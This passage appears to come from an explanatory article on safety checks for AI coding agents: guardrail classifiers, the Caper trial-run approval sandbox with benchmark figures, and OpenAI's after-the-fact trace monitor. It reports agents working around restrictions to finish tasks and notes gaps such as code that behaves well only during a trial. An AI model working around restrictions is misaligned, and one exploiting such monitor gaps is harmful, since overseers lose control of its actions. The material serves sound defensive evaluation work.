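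Two of the eight guardrails tested, Qwen3.5-27B (a general model that reasoned before it answered) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, were right on all 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, which classifies harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Some models can therefore judge accurately whether an action is permitted when they are given the policy and the evidence. In a coding session, nobody lays out the evidence this way, and the classifier has to infer what the user agreed to from a remark like "clean up the PR".

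Jing and colleagues also found that a guardrail can block an operation without recognising a problem. They asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review with findings and evidence. It let through none of the 80 forbidden operations and only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. Most of its answers had the wrong format, and the system blocked the operation whenever it couldn't read the answer. This accounted for 58 of the blocked forbidden operations, while the model had refused the other 22. When software forced the output into the right format, the model still let no forbidden operation through and allowed 71 lawful ones.

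A mostly broken judge can look perfect in a system that fails closed. Teams should count unreadable answers separately from refusals and always test guardrails on permitted actions too.

Adding a second reviewer can also block far more lawful requests than forbidden ones. On 1,215 access requests from public examples, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of 767 lawful ones. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree as well removed the one wrong approval, but also 171 correct ones. If only 1% of requests were forbidden, the same rates would mean about 10,000 additional wrong refusals for each additional forbidden request stopped, although this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single error. A second reviewer helped more when it was the better model. Adding Qwen3.5-27B as a check on the smaller Qwen model removed 260 of the smaller model's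 261 wrong approvals and only eight of its correct ones.

### Approving a command after a trial run

Even a classifier that correctly identifies everything the user consented to can't judge a command whose effects are hidden. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile gives for it, which may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Caper, which runs each shell command before anyone approves it.

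Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, disconnects the container from the network, then runs the agent's command and records what it does. Code reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any passwords or keys the command read. A model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

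One of the two benchmarks, SABER, has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfill a request does harm, such as leaking a password. The other, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that covertly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
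|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same agent, approving model and software. The approving model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so the auto mode row does not measure the classifier that Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic's own model might do better or worse on SABER.

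A better model would help much less on the twins. A classifier that receives only requests and tool calls can't distinguish the dangerous command from its harmless twin, so it can only block both or allow both. Mohammadi's reply-only judge likewise received the same text for faulty and sound runs. When Wu and colleagues withheld the effects report from Caper's approver, the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Having a model predict the effects reduced the harm but didn't change that figure, because a prediction couldn't establish that a harmless tool was harmless.

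Auto mode's default policy may also explain some of its result. The programmer Simon Willison printed part of the built-in rules, which allow the agent to delete local files in the project folder. Those rules might allow some of the hidden deletions that YoloFS-Ext counts as harm, even if the classifier could see them.

Caper blocks the network because, like the edit automaton of Ligatti and colleagues, it can't take back a message that has already been sent. The report still shows attempted connections, but commands that need a response from an outside service, and tools that depend on the time or on chance, may behave differently in the trial. Neither benchmark tests code that behaves well only during the trial.

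Otherwise the added time and expense are small. The approver took about three seconds per decision with or without the report, the sandbox added half a second to an allowed command, and the price per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. But the agent finished fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), because it more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user.

### Reading the traces afterwards

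In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors its employees' coding agents after they act, reading 99.9% of their traces. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It receives everything withheld from auto mode's classifier, including the agent's reasoning and the tool results. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

With the full trace, the monitor can detect problems that develop over many steps, and it can take longer because nobody is waiting for an answer. But half an hour is too late to stop a deletion, so the monitor mainly helps OpenAI find out what its agents do wrong and then change their training or add a block. The most common problem resembled Anthropic's overeager actions, with agents working around restrictions to finish what the user had asked for. OpenAI reported no case of deliberate sabotage.

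OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of traces. If there were 20 million traces, that is one alert in 20,000. This rate is weak evidence of how often the agents misbehaved, because OpenAI has not published a miss rate. OpenAI does say that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and the problems they overlook may also be hard for a monitor to detect.

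Reading a random sample of unflagged traces would be an impractical way to look for missed cases. If they were as common as alerts, reviewers would need to read about 60,000 traces for a 95% chance of finding one. Planting known faults in copies of real traces would be more practical, though planted faults may be easier to catch. OpenAI also has several monitors, including some older models, read each trace, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

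In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning traces had become less dependable for monitoring. This doesn't affect auto mode's classifier, because it never reads the agent's reasoning. But that also means it can't detect a harmful aim that shows only in the reasoning, so Anthropic regards blocking actions and reading reasoning as complementary.
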